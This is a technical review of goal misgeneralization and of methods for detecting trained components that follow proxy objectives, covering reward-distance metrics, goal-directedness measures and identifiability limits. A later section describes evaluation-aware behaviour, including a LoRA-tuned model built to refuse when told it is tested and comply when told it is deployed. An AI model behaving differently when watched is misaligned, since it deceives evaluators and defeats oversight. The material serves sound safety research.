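# Detecting when a trained component pursues a different objective from the one it was given

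## What it means for a trained component to pursue another objective

Machine learning replaces hand-written instructions with a search. Engineers choose a score, supply examples, and let an algorithm adjust the system's internal numbers (its weights) until it scores well. Usually nobody knows exactly what rule the resulting system follows. It may follow the rule the engineers intended, or another rule that happened to give the same answers on the training examples, in which case the difference appears only on other kinds of input. AI safety researchers describe a system that follows such an unintended rule as pursuing a different objective from the one its designers gave it, though they disagree about how literally to take the word "pursuing".

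### The specified objective, the training signal and the learned objective

The specified objective is what the designers say the system should achieve, such as "pass on the correct answer". No algorithm can train directly on a sentence like that, so the designers compute a training signal to stand in for it. This is either a loss, which training reduces, or a reward, which training increases. The learned objective is the goal that best predicts what the trained system does, including on inputs unlike its training data. It describes the system's behaviour and need not be represented anywhere in the weights.

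*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes two failures. Goal misspecification occurs when the training objective fails to capture what people wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that looks right during training but turns out to be wrong in deployment. Misgeneralization can happen even when the specification is perfect, and one system can have both faults.

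This section covers misgeneralization, the gap between the training signal and the learned objective. It is easier to distinguish from misspecification in theory than in practice, because someone who catches a system misbehaving sees only the result and has to examine the training signal to find out which step failed.

### Adapters and connectors

A component is any separately trained part of a larger system, such as a policy that chooses an agent's actions, a reward model that scores another model's outputs, or a router that decides which model gets a query or which answer to pass on.

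An adapter changes a large model without retraining it. Language models do most of their work by multiplying lists of numbers by large weight matrices. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation, freezes those matrices and trains small ones alongside them. For a frozen matrix W₀ the change is

ΔW = BA

where B has as many rows as W₀, A has as many columns, and the dimension they share, the rank, is small. For an input a, the layer now computes W₀a + BAa. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, and gives 4,096 as a typical width for the frozen matrix. On a square matrix of that size the adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, against nearly 16.8 million in W₀. Everything that training changed sits in those two small matrices, and removing them gives back the original model.

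A connector joins models. Systems that combine several language models, or agents, normally have them exchange text, which is slow and costs computation at both ends. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, study an alternative in which the sender passes on its internal states. Let h stand for those states while the sender works on a query q. The connector, which they call a link, turns them into

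z = f(h)

and the receiver takes in z next to the original query, much as if z were some extra words in its prompt. These vectors are the latent message. Both agents stay frozen, and training changes only the weights inside f. In the supervised version it minimises −log p(y | q, z), which is small when the receiver finds the reference answer y likely.

That loss measures only the receiver's answer, not the message. A z that carries the sender's reasoning and a z that only pushes the receiver towards answering get the same loss if they make the reference answer equally likely. This is a practical concern, since Huzaifa and colleagues found that training connectors on harmless data alone made their systems more likely to comply with harmful requests.

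### An invented router

Suppose a small router receives a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and must forward the correct one. The training labels are always right, so the objective is not misspecified. But suppose also that the longer answer is correct in 95% of the training examples, and that length is much easier to compute than correctness.

This training might produce a router that always picks the longer answer, or one that judges the answers themselves and is right 95% of the time, whatever their length.

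| Test items | "Pick the longer" | True judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary items | 950 correct | about 950 correct |
| – the 950 where the longer answer is right | 950 | about 903 |
| – the 50 where the shorter answer is right | 0 | about 47 |
| In use, longer answer right 60% of the time | 60% | 95% |

A proxy objective is a different goal that scores as well as the specified one on the training data, here "pick the longer answer". The ordinary test can't show which of the two the judge is pursuing. A larger test doesn't help, because the expected score is the same either way, and chance alone moves the judge's total by about seven items from one sample of 1,000 to the next. Only the 50 items where the shorter answer is right can distinguish the two objectives. These are disagreement cases, which are inputs on which the specified objective and the proxy objective call for different actions.

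A perfect judge would beat both routers, so training would favour judging. But training has no reason to favour judging when the truth is so hard to determine that the best achievable judge does no better than the shortcut. The tester also has to think of length before they can pick out the 50 cases. If the shortcut were less obvious, they would see a 95% score and not know which cases to check.

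Length is a realistic example of a shortcut. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in the datasets that train reward models, so those models can learn to treat length as a stand-in for quality. Models that judge answers also tend to favor longer ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, when human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so this is a tendency rather than a fixed rule like the invented router's.

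*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this by subtracting a judge's accuracy where the shorter answer is right from its accuracy where the longer one is. The invented length rule would score 100 points and the true judge zero. The paper also shows the collapse in practice with a related shortcut, favouring the more informative answer. Its judges still scored above 65% on a benchmark where this shortcut was misleading in 32% of cases, but their accuracy fell to slightly above guessing when the researchers raised that share to half.

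Researchers can also construct cases where the intended objective and a proxy for it disagree. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares three answers to each maths question: a concise correct one (about 171 words on average), a padded correct one (477 words on average) and an incorrect one. Padding changes an answer's length but not its correctness, so any difference in reward between the two correct answers comes from the padding. An older reward model gave padded answers higher rewards, while some state-of-the-art models penalise them, which suggests that correcting for one proxy can leave a model with the opposite one.

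Real routers mostly choose between models, and in that setting the two gaps are harder to tell apart. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested a router on simple coding, maths, translation and factual queries that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one, and the router sent all of them to the strong model. It seems to have learned to route by category instead of judging difficulty.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six commercial routers in 14 settings. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost. The routers' choices barely tracked difficulty, with a correlation never above 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, and most routers sent nearly all the queries from one source to one model. The fault may lie mainly in the training signal rather than in misgeneralization, because the usual measure, accuracy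 against cost, rewards much of this behaviour. A strong model's advantage over a weak one peaks on moderately hard queries and shrinks on the hardest, where both tend to fail, so a router that maximises this measure gains little by paying for the strong model on the hardest queries. Wang and colleagues cannot be sure that the commercial routers were trained this way, only that their makers probably measure them this way.

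A drop in accuracy also doesn't always point to a different goal. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six router designs on science and engineering questions and tested them on the humanities and social sciences. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than that of versions trained on the full mix. A loss like that may just reflect a lack of training in subjects such as history.

### From mesa-optimization to goal misgeneralization

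Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training is itself an optimizer, and its objective is called the base objective. If training happens to produce a network that also runs such a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective its search uses is the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended.

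Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer pseudo-aligned when its objective matches the base objective on past training data but not robustly beyond it. In their toy example, an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical rewards during training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may pursue either. This is a harder case than the invented router because the training data contain no cases where the two objectives differ.

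In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used rewards to train game-playing agents, including one that learned to run to the end of the level in CoinRun instead of to the coin. They first called this an "objective robustness failure", then in a later version adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The new term came with a looser concept. Langosco and colleagues compare the reward the designers intended with the one the agent appears to optimize, which doesn't require showing that the agent performs a search internally.

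Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond training by reward. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each containing two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. Gopher asked the right questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but when it had none, the model still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples were equally consistent with asking only for what is needed and with always asking something first.

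*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) still lists mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization as two separate mechanisms by which a model can end up with goals its developers did not choose.

### Must the objective be inside the component?

"Objective" has two meanings in this literature, and they require different evidence. In the stricter sense, a component has an objective only if it represents one internally and uses it to make choices. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't optimize for anything, because the person who designed it did the optimizing. Most image classifiers don't optimize for anything either. For people, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) similarly describes having a goal, such as running the Boston marathon, as having a mental state that steers behaviour towards achieving it.

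In the looser sense, a component's objective is the best description of what it does. The definition from Shah and colleagues requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise describes policies that "behave as if in pursuit of the proxy goal". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes an intermediate position. It discusses misgeneralization under the heading of internally represented goals, but its analysis is also meant to cover policies that do not plan with an explicit world model.

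One reason to examine a component's internals is to predict what it will do. If a planner has a faulty objective, better knowledge of the world makes it more competent at pursuing that objective, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, and general improvement will not fix the fault. Another reason is that behavioural tests can mislead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that a system with other goals could behave well when doing so served those goals, and that consistent failure may only mean a lack of ability.

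Their own experiment shows how hard it can be to attribute a goal to a model. They placed a language model in a grid world with a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it, so the key could have been either a goal or a distraction. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and recovered a rough map of where the agent and the target were, along with some planned moves. The map is informative, but it falls some way short of an objective that guides a search.

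Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are sceptical of both approaches. They observe that in a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese looks just like one wandering at random. Where there is cheese, the mouse's behaviour rarely settles whether it wants this piece, any piece, or simply to stop being hungry. Examining the system's internal states does not remove the problem, because someone must still decide which states count as which goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective measure.

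Probably no finite set of observations can determine a goal to the last detail. The hypothetical router might prefer more words, more characters, or more facts. But detection often doesn't require that much detail. The designers want to know whether "pick the correct answer" still predicts what the router does. In the 50 disagreement cases, that rule predicted none of the router's choices, while length predicted 47, so the rule fails there whichever version of length the router prefers.

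Only the looser sense of pursuing an objective applies to a small connector. The formula z = f(h) maps one set of numbers to another without listing candidate messages, scoring them and choosing the best, so under the 2019 definition the connector, like the bottle cap, is not an optimizer. A very large connector might be an exception, since Hubinger and colleagues allow that optimization could arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. An adapter is a less clear case because, although the product BA does nothing by itself, the model it modifies may well plan, and the adapter can change the goal of that planning.

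The looser sense excludes objectives written after the fact to fit whatever a thing does, because they can't be used to predict its behavior. Without that limit everything would qualify, even a bottle cap, which "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. "Pick the longer" qualifies because it is a short rule that predicts which answer the router will choose from a pair it has never seen, and it could turn out to be false.

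The looser sense also has stronger and weaker versions, and the difference matters for small components. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little tuning would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch. A router that has only learned to compare lengths might fail that test, and its mistakes would then count as a lack of ability. Langosco and colleagues require only low reward and behaviour that still seems aimed at something. Their standard is easier to apply to a connector, because the ability to do the task properly is mostly in the frozen models on either side of it.

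## Theory: measuring the gap and its limits

Two components that have both learned a proxy objective can differ greatly in how much harm it does. Theorists have measured the gap between the learned and specified objectives in several ways. They compare the specified reward a component collects with what it could have collected, compare the learned reward directly with the specified one, or test how well a given goal predicts what the component does.

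These measures use notation from reinforcement learning. A component in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. J(π) is the average total reward that π earns when the reward at each later step is multiplied by another factor of γ (between 0 and 1). The simplest case is a router that makes one choice per question, which takes a single step.

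### The loss in specified reward

Let J_D(π) be the specified reward that π earns on inputs drawn from D. The loss is

L_D(π) = (max J_D − J_D(π)) / (max J_D − min J_D)

where max J_D and min J_D are the totals of the best and worst possible policies. A loss of 0 means that no policy would have done better, and a loss of 1 that none would have done worse. D should be a shifted distribution, meaning inputs unlike the training data, or a set of disagreement cases, since a good proxy loses almost nothing on the training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, argue for dividing by the range, because the raw difference depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward.

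*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and nobody notices the mismatch. Once A is out of reach, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. Suppose the specified reward is 2 for each move to A, 1 for B and 0 for C, while the learned reward is 2, 0 and 1. The agent's loss per move is then 0 when A is reachable and 1 when it isn't.

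Incompetence can also cause a high loss, but an agent that doesn't know what to do when A closes would choose between B and C at random and lose 0.5. A loss well above that is hard to attribute to incompetence, because the agent has to tell B from C to pick the wrong one every time.

The range from the best policy to the worst is not always the right scale. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent can fall short of the best policy and still be useful, while the worst policy would take a capable and malicious agent, which is rarely the concern. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is harmful. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The degree of catastrophe is how far an agent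 has fallen from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, so a robot that knocks over a vase scores badly but not catastrophically.

The baseline suits adapters well because it takes only one extra test run with the adapter removed. The orthogonal value is mainly useful for proofs, because its definition relies on the shortest program that generates a course of events, and no general procedure can find that program.

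### The distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to identical decisions. Tripling every reward doesn't change the agent's decisions, and neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where the potential Φ assigns a number to every state. The agent gains extra reward when it enters a state with high potential and loses it when it leaves.

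Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both changes. It first converts each reward to a standard, or canonical, form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, S′ and A stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the evaluator chooses, and E is the average over those draws. Inside the bracket, the first two terms cancel whatever the potential added at s′ and at s, and the last removes any constant offset. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen spread of moves, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

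D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

The three-state example shows why the first step matters. With γ = 0.5 and equal weight on all nine moves, we can make a disguised copy of the specified reward by tripling it and then shaping it with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 and Φ(C) = 20.

| Reward | Move to A | Move to B | Move to C | Canonical values for A, B, C | EPIC distance from the specified reward |
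|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| Copy, starting from A | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3, 0, −3 | 0 |
| Copy, starting from B | −4 | −2 | 0 | 3, 0, −3 | 0 |
| Copy, starting from C | −14 | −12 | −10 | 3, 0, −3 | 0 |
| Proxy | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 |

At every step the copy gives the highest immediate reward for moving to C, yet it favours the same behaviour as the original. An agent that starts in A and stays there gets a total reward of 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12, while one that moves to C and stays there gets 10 − 5 − 2.5 − … = 0. The canonical form shows the same agreement. For the copy's move from A to C, the formula gives 10 + 0.5 × (−12) − 8 − 0.5 × (−2) = −3, where −12 is the average reward for moves out of C, 8 the average for moves out of A, and −2 the average over all moves. This is three times the original's −1, and the same ratio holds for the other moves, so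 the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

The proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the original and a distance of 0.5 from it. Without the canonical step, the copy would have a correlation of about −0.20 and a distance of 0.77, so an evaluator would reject the harmless copy and prefer the proxy.

EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a true metric, because it can give zero distance to two different rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this property is needed to recognise rewards that have different values but favour the same policies.

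Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the damage. If π₁ is the best policy for the specified reward R₁ and π₂ the best for the learned reward R₂, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here J₁ is the total under R₁, ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of R₁, and K grows when the policies make moves to which the evaluator gave little weight. The loss therefore shrinks to zero as the distance does, even in an untested environment, provided the evaluator covered the moves that occur there. The bound can still be useless as an estimate of the loss. In the three-state example, K is at least 9 because a settled policy repeats one move that has a ninth of the weight. The right-hand side is then well over 100, while the actual loss with A closed is 2.

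*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on unfamiliar moves outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. It proposes an alternative, DARD, that takes account of which moves the environment allows. Gleave and colleagues included impossible moves in EPIC on purpose, because they may become possible in deployment. Whether to include unfamiliar moves is an awkward choice when looking for misgeneralization, because a proxy would show up on the same moves where the learned reward is noisiest.

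### What STARC corrects

Skalse and colleagues found two gaps in EPIC's guarantees. The bound above scales with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in return. A policy can therefore lose nearly all of that difference even when the EPIC distance is small. Two rewards can also rank all policies identically in every environment and still have an EPIC distance above zero.

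STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that closes both gaps. One version of its canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is now drawn from the states that action a really leads to, and V(s) is the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would earn from s onwards. Averaging over real outcomes removes a disguise that EPIC leaves in place. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, paying 1 for each is equivalent to paying 5 for one and −3 for the other, because no policy can choose between the outcomes. STARC then divides c(R) by its size and measures the distance d between the results.

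Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U. They also proved a matching lower bound, so that a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies exists for which trusting R₂ is costly. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

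Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the environment, which helps in the three-state example. While A is open, the proxy's STARC distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.5, the same as its EPIC distance. Once A closes, only B and C remain. The proxy ranks them in the wrong order, so the STARC distance rises to 1. But the evaluator has to know that A will close and compute the distance for that environment.

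Experiments also show the improvement, although it is moderate. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance by sampling, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the correct value was zero. The estimates still ranked the candidates correctly, with a reward for a partly wrong target at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the reversed reward at 1.71. With this much noise, an evaluator can tell which of two rewards is closer to the specified one but not whether either is equivalent to it.

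All of these distances require learned and true reward functions that a computer can evaluate. A reward model outputs its learned reward, but Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A router or connector has no explicit reward function, so someone would first have to infer one from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

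MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, work from the policy itself. They start from the looser, predictive sense of having a goal, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

U is the candidate goal, written as a utility function. D is a decision, Pa_D is what the system observes when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π averages over what the real policy π does. The first logarithm scores how well a model policy π′ predicts the choice, and the second is the score of a blind guess, which is subtracted from the first.

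The model policies π′ represent pursuit of U at every level of skill. For each achievable level of utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It pursues the goal expertly when β is large, chooses at random when β = 0, and avoids the goal when β is negative.

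In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts "towards the cheese" with probability 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction probability 0.5 scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Like the reward distances, MEG does not change with the scale of the utility.

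A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. Anyone using MEG on disagreement cases needs this change. Without it, the invented router that always picks the longer answer would get the maximum score for pursuing correctness on those cases, because it is wrong every time.

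The measure can also give a high score to a goal that nobody specified. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and scored the best policy for each size. The policy's directedness towards the actual reward fell as the target grew, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But when they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if those were its only goal. Both goals fit this behaviour, but the narrower one predicts it better, even though the agent was optimal for the wider one.

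A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the evaluator measures. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against the text it outputs. If the evaluator leaves out the variable the system's goal depends on, a strongly goal-directed system can get a low score. The score also applies to only one distribution of situations, and a proxy goal that predicts behaviour well on the training distribution gets a high score there. Finally, the algorithm must run different policies in the environment, which is easy in a grid world but much harder for a deployed system.

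One theorem implies that a system's final goal is hard to identify. If a system can affect its target only through an intermediate variable, it is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. For example, an agent that has to pass through a door to reach its reward will appear at least as goal-directed towards the door as towards the reward.

### Why behaviour underdetermines the objective

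EPIC ignores potential shaping by design, and watching an agent doesn't reveal it either. Over a run of T steps, the shaping terms add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. The first term approaches zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Gleave and colleagues also cite their converse result that any other kind of added term changes the best policies for some reward in some environment.

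This ambiguity is harmless, because an agent with a shaped reward acts the same way everywhere as one with the original reward. Confusing B with C is not harmless, because the two rewards agree only while A is open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which ambiguities remain for different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data from a single environment.

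| What the observer has | What the observer still cannot tell |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Which of the many rewards with those same best actions is the true one |
| The choices of an agent whose mistakes become rarer as they become costlier | Potential shaping, and how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes |
| Recorded runs of that same agent | The above, and the reward for any move it can never reach |
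| Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, by a judge whose errors follow that pattern | Only the reward for impossible moves |

A perfect agent's behavior reveals only which action is best. If an agent errs more often when less is at stake, its mistakes also reveal how much better one action is than another, but only to an observer who knows the exact pattern of the errors. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models of behavior, and trained components probably don't either.

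The table describes what an observer can learn about the environment in which the evidence was collected. Those conclusions can fail when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability in training, and the reward is 1 either way. For any number L, a reward of L for Y and 2 − L for X has the same average and produces the same behaviour. If the action always leads to Y after deployment, its reward under this alternative is L, which could be a million or minus a million. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for any choice of values, some reward fits the training evidence perfectly and takes those values wherever the new environment behaves differently.

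The result holds only if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, not just on the state and the action. Real training also doesn't select at random among all the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. But that behaviour doesn't show that the learned objective will carry over, so any confidence that it will has to rest on an assumption about what training tends to produce.

### Components that can recognise a test

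So far the component has behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops that assumption. Let π_θ(a | h, z) be the probability of response a after the interaction history h, where θ is a hypothesis about how the component behaves everywhere. The new ingredient is z, which stands for anything the component can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the style of a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

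- The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
- The possible policies include some whose behaviour depends on z.
- At least two hypotheses lead to the same behaviour on every tested history and to different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these conditions, no test based on that set of histories can distinguish the two hypotheses better than guessing, however its records are scored. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the component's responses, averaged over z. The inputs and z have the same distribution under both hypotheses, and the responses agree by assumption, so every record is equally likely under both.

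The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof never uses the second assumption, but the second makes the third more believable, because a component with a signal like z can answer the same question differently in a test and in use. Without such a signal, evaluators could keep adding test questions until few important ones were left untested.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment:

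V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of behaviour, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the component observes, Z, and the regime it is in, R. If the component cannot tell the regimes apart, I and V are both zero. But the bound guarantees little unless I is very small. When I is 0.01, the difference can still be as large as 14 percentage points, and limiting it to one point requires I to be no more than 0.00005.

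In a simulation of this problem, each of two agents crosses a grid containing lethal lava, and blue guardrails line the bridge in every test layout. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the conditional one 0.008%. In deployment, where guardrails were present only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. If the guardrails are treated as either present or absent, I(Z; R) is about 0.22 and the bound allows a difference of up to 66 percentage points.

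Santos-Grueiro then built the Chameleon, a language model with this property. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a LoRA adapter on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label meaning "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and one meaning "comply" when told that it was deployed. On new prompts with the exact instructions used in training, it chose the intended label every time.

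This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can put such a switch in a small adapter. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as an answer to the objection that training favours simpler policies. That goes too far, because his training data rewarded the switch directly. The result doesn't show whether training would produce one without that reward.

The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Most of the drop was a simple breakdown, because the model produced no valid label in two thirds of the cases. When it did produce one, it almost always refused, and it complied in only one of the 1,440 cases meant to signal deployment. Santos-Grueiro instead reads the drop as a sign that the model follows a different policy once the evaluation is less explicit. An evaluator who varied the wording would probably soon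 have noticed something odd about this model.

Ordinary testing can still establish a good deal despite the theorem. One bad answer refutes the claim that a component never gives bad answers. If the test items are drawn at random from real use and the component can't distinguish them from other inputs, then after 1,000 items without a failure we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

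### What interventions and internal access add

The usual reply is that evaluators can intervene as well as watch. In the three-state example, there are six ways to rank A, B and C without ties. If the agent chooses A, two rankings remain possible. If evaluators then close A and watch the agent choose again, only one remains. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources of evidence reduces the ambiguity whenever each source reveals something the other doesn't. They add that most kinds of evidence from the same environment leave similar ambiguities, so a new environment usually helps more than another type of data from the old one.

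In the lava simulation, the conditional agent failed in 48% of deployment episodes. Nearly all of those failures must have come from the half without guardrails, so its failure rate there was about 97%. Removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would have been an intervention that exposed the problem, which 100,000 episodes with guardrails had not revealed. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that interventions might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, from spurious goals that only correlate with the true ones.

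But someone has to think of the cue first, as with the router's preference for length, and 20 cues, each present or absent, already give more than a million combinations. Skalse and colleagues' transfer result also applies here, since agreement in ten environments implies nothing about an eleventh without an assumption about how the component generalises.

Access to internals also helps. Santos-Grueiro proposes recording the component's internal states along with its answers. A model that is always careful and one that is careful only in tests may give the same answer by different computations, in which case the recorded states differ. He does not claim that current interpretability tools are good enough to guarantee telling the two models apart.

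Even two equally careful models will differ internally if they are trained from different random starting points, so a difference in internal states is not by itself evidence of a different objective. Recorded activations are also a finite sample. If the conditional model computes exactly what the careful one does until a certain cue appears, no recording made without that cue will distinguish them.

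A frozen component's weights offer more than recordings do, because anyone who has all of them can in principle compute its response to any input. The difficulty is finding the inputs that matter among far too many to try, or understanding the weights well enough not to need those inputs.

How hard that is depends on the component. Santos-Grueiro notes that his result could fail for very restricted policies, such as linear ones, and some connectors may be nearly that restricted. If a connector is a purely linear map from 4,096 numbers, its responses to 4,096 independent inputs determine its response to every other input. The evaluator could then predict every message it sends, but not what the receiver will do with it. If the sender's internal states indicate that a test is under way, even a linear connector can pass that information to the receiver, a full language model that can act on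 it. The evaluator therefore has to test the connector together with the models on either side.

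## Behavioural tests on small agents with a known reward

Small games remove several of the obstacles that the theory describes. Researchers write the reward themselves, so they can compute it for every move, and they can rearrange the levels at will. This makes games well suited to studying whether trained agents keep their skills while pursuing the wrong goal, and how a tester can detect this.

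### Scoring both goals

Researchers train an agent on levels where the specified goal and a proxy call for the same behaviour, then test it on levels where they call for different behaviour. An agent can earn a low return on the specified goal because it is incompetent or because it is pursuing the proxy, so the researchers also compute the return it would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. They don't use this proxy return in training.

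| Specified return in the test | Proxy return in the test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent learned the specified goal |
| Low | High | The agent learned the proxy |
| Low | Low | The agent lost its skills, or it pursues a goal that nobody scored |
| High | High | The test levels don't separate the two goals |

A third score, the specified return on ordinary levels, shows whether the agent had the skills in the first place.

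Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling a loss of skill from a changed goal. It compares two explanations of a recorded run τ. On the first, the system is an "agent" that pursues some reward R. On the second, it is a "device" d, a fixed rule that turns what it sees into an action without any goal. The probability of the run under each explanation is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

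p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η is the weight that each reward or rule gets before anyone has seen the run. Goal misgeneralization then means that the test reward is low and that p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted paths instead of trained agents. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better fit.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
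|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, random steps until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
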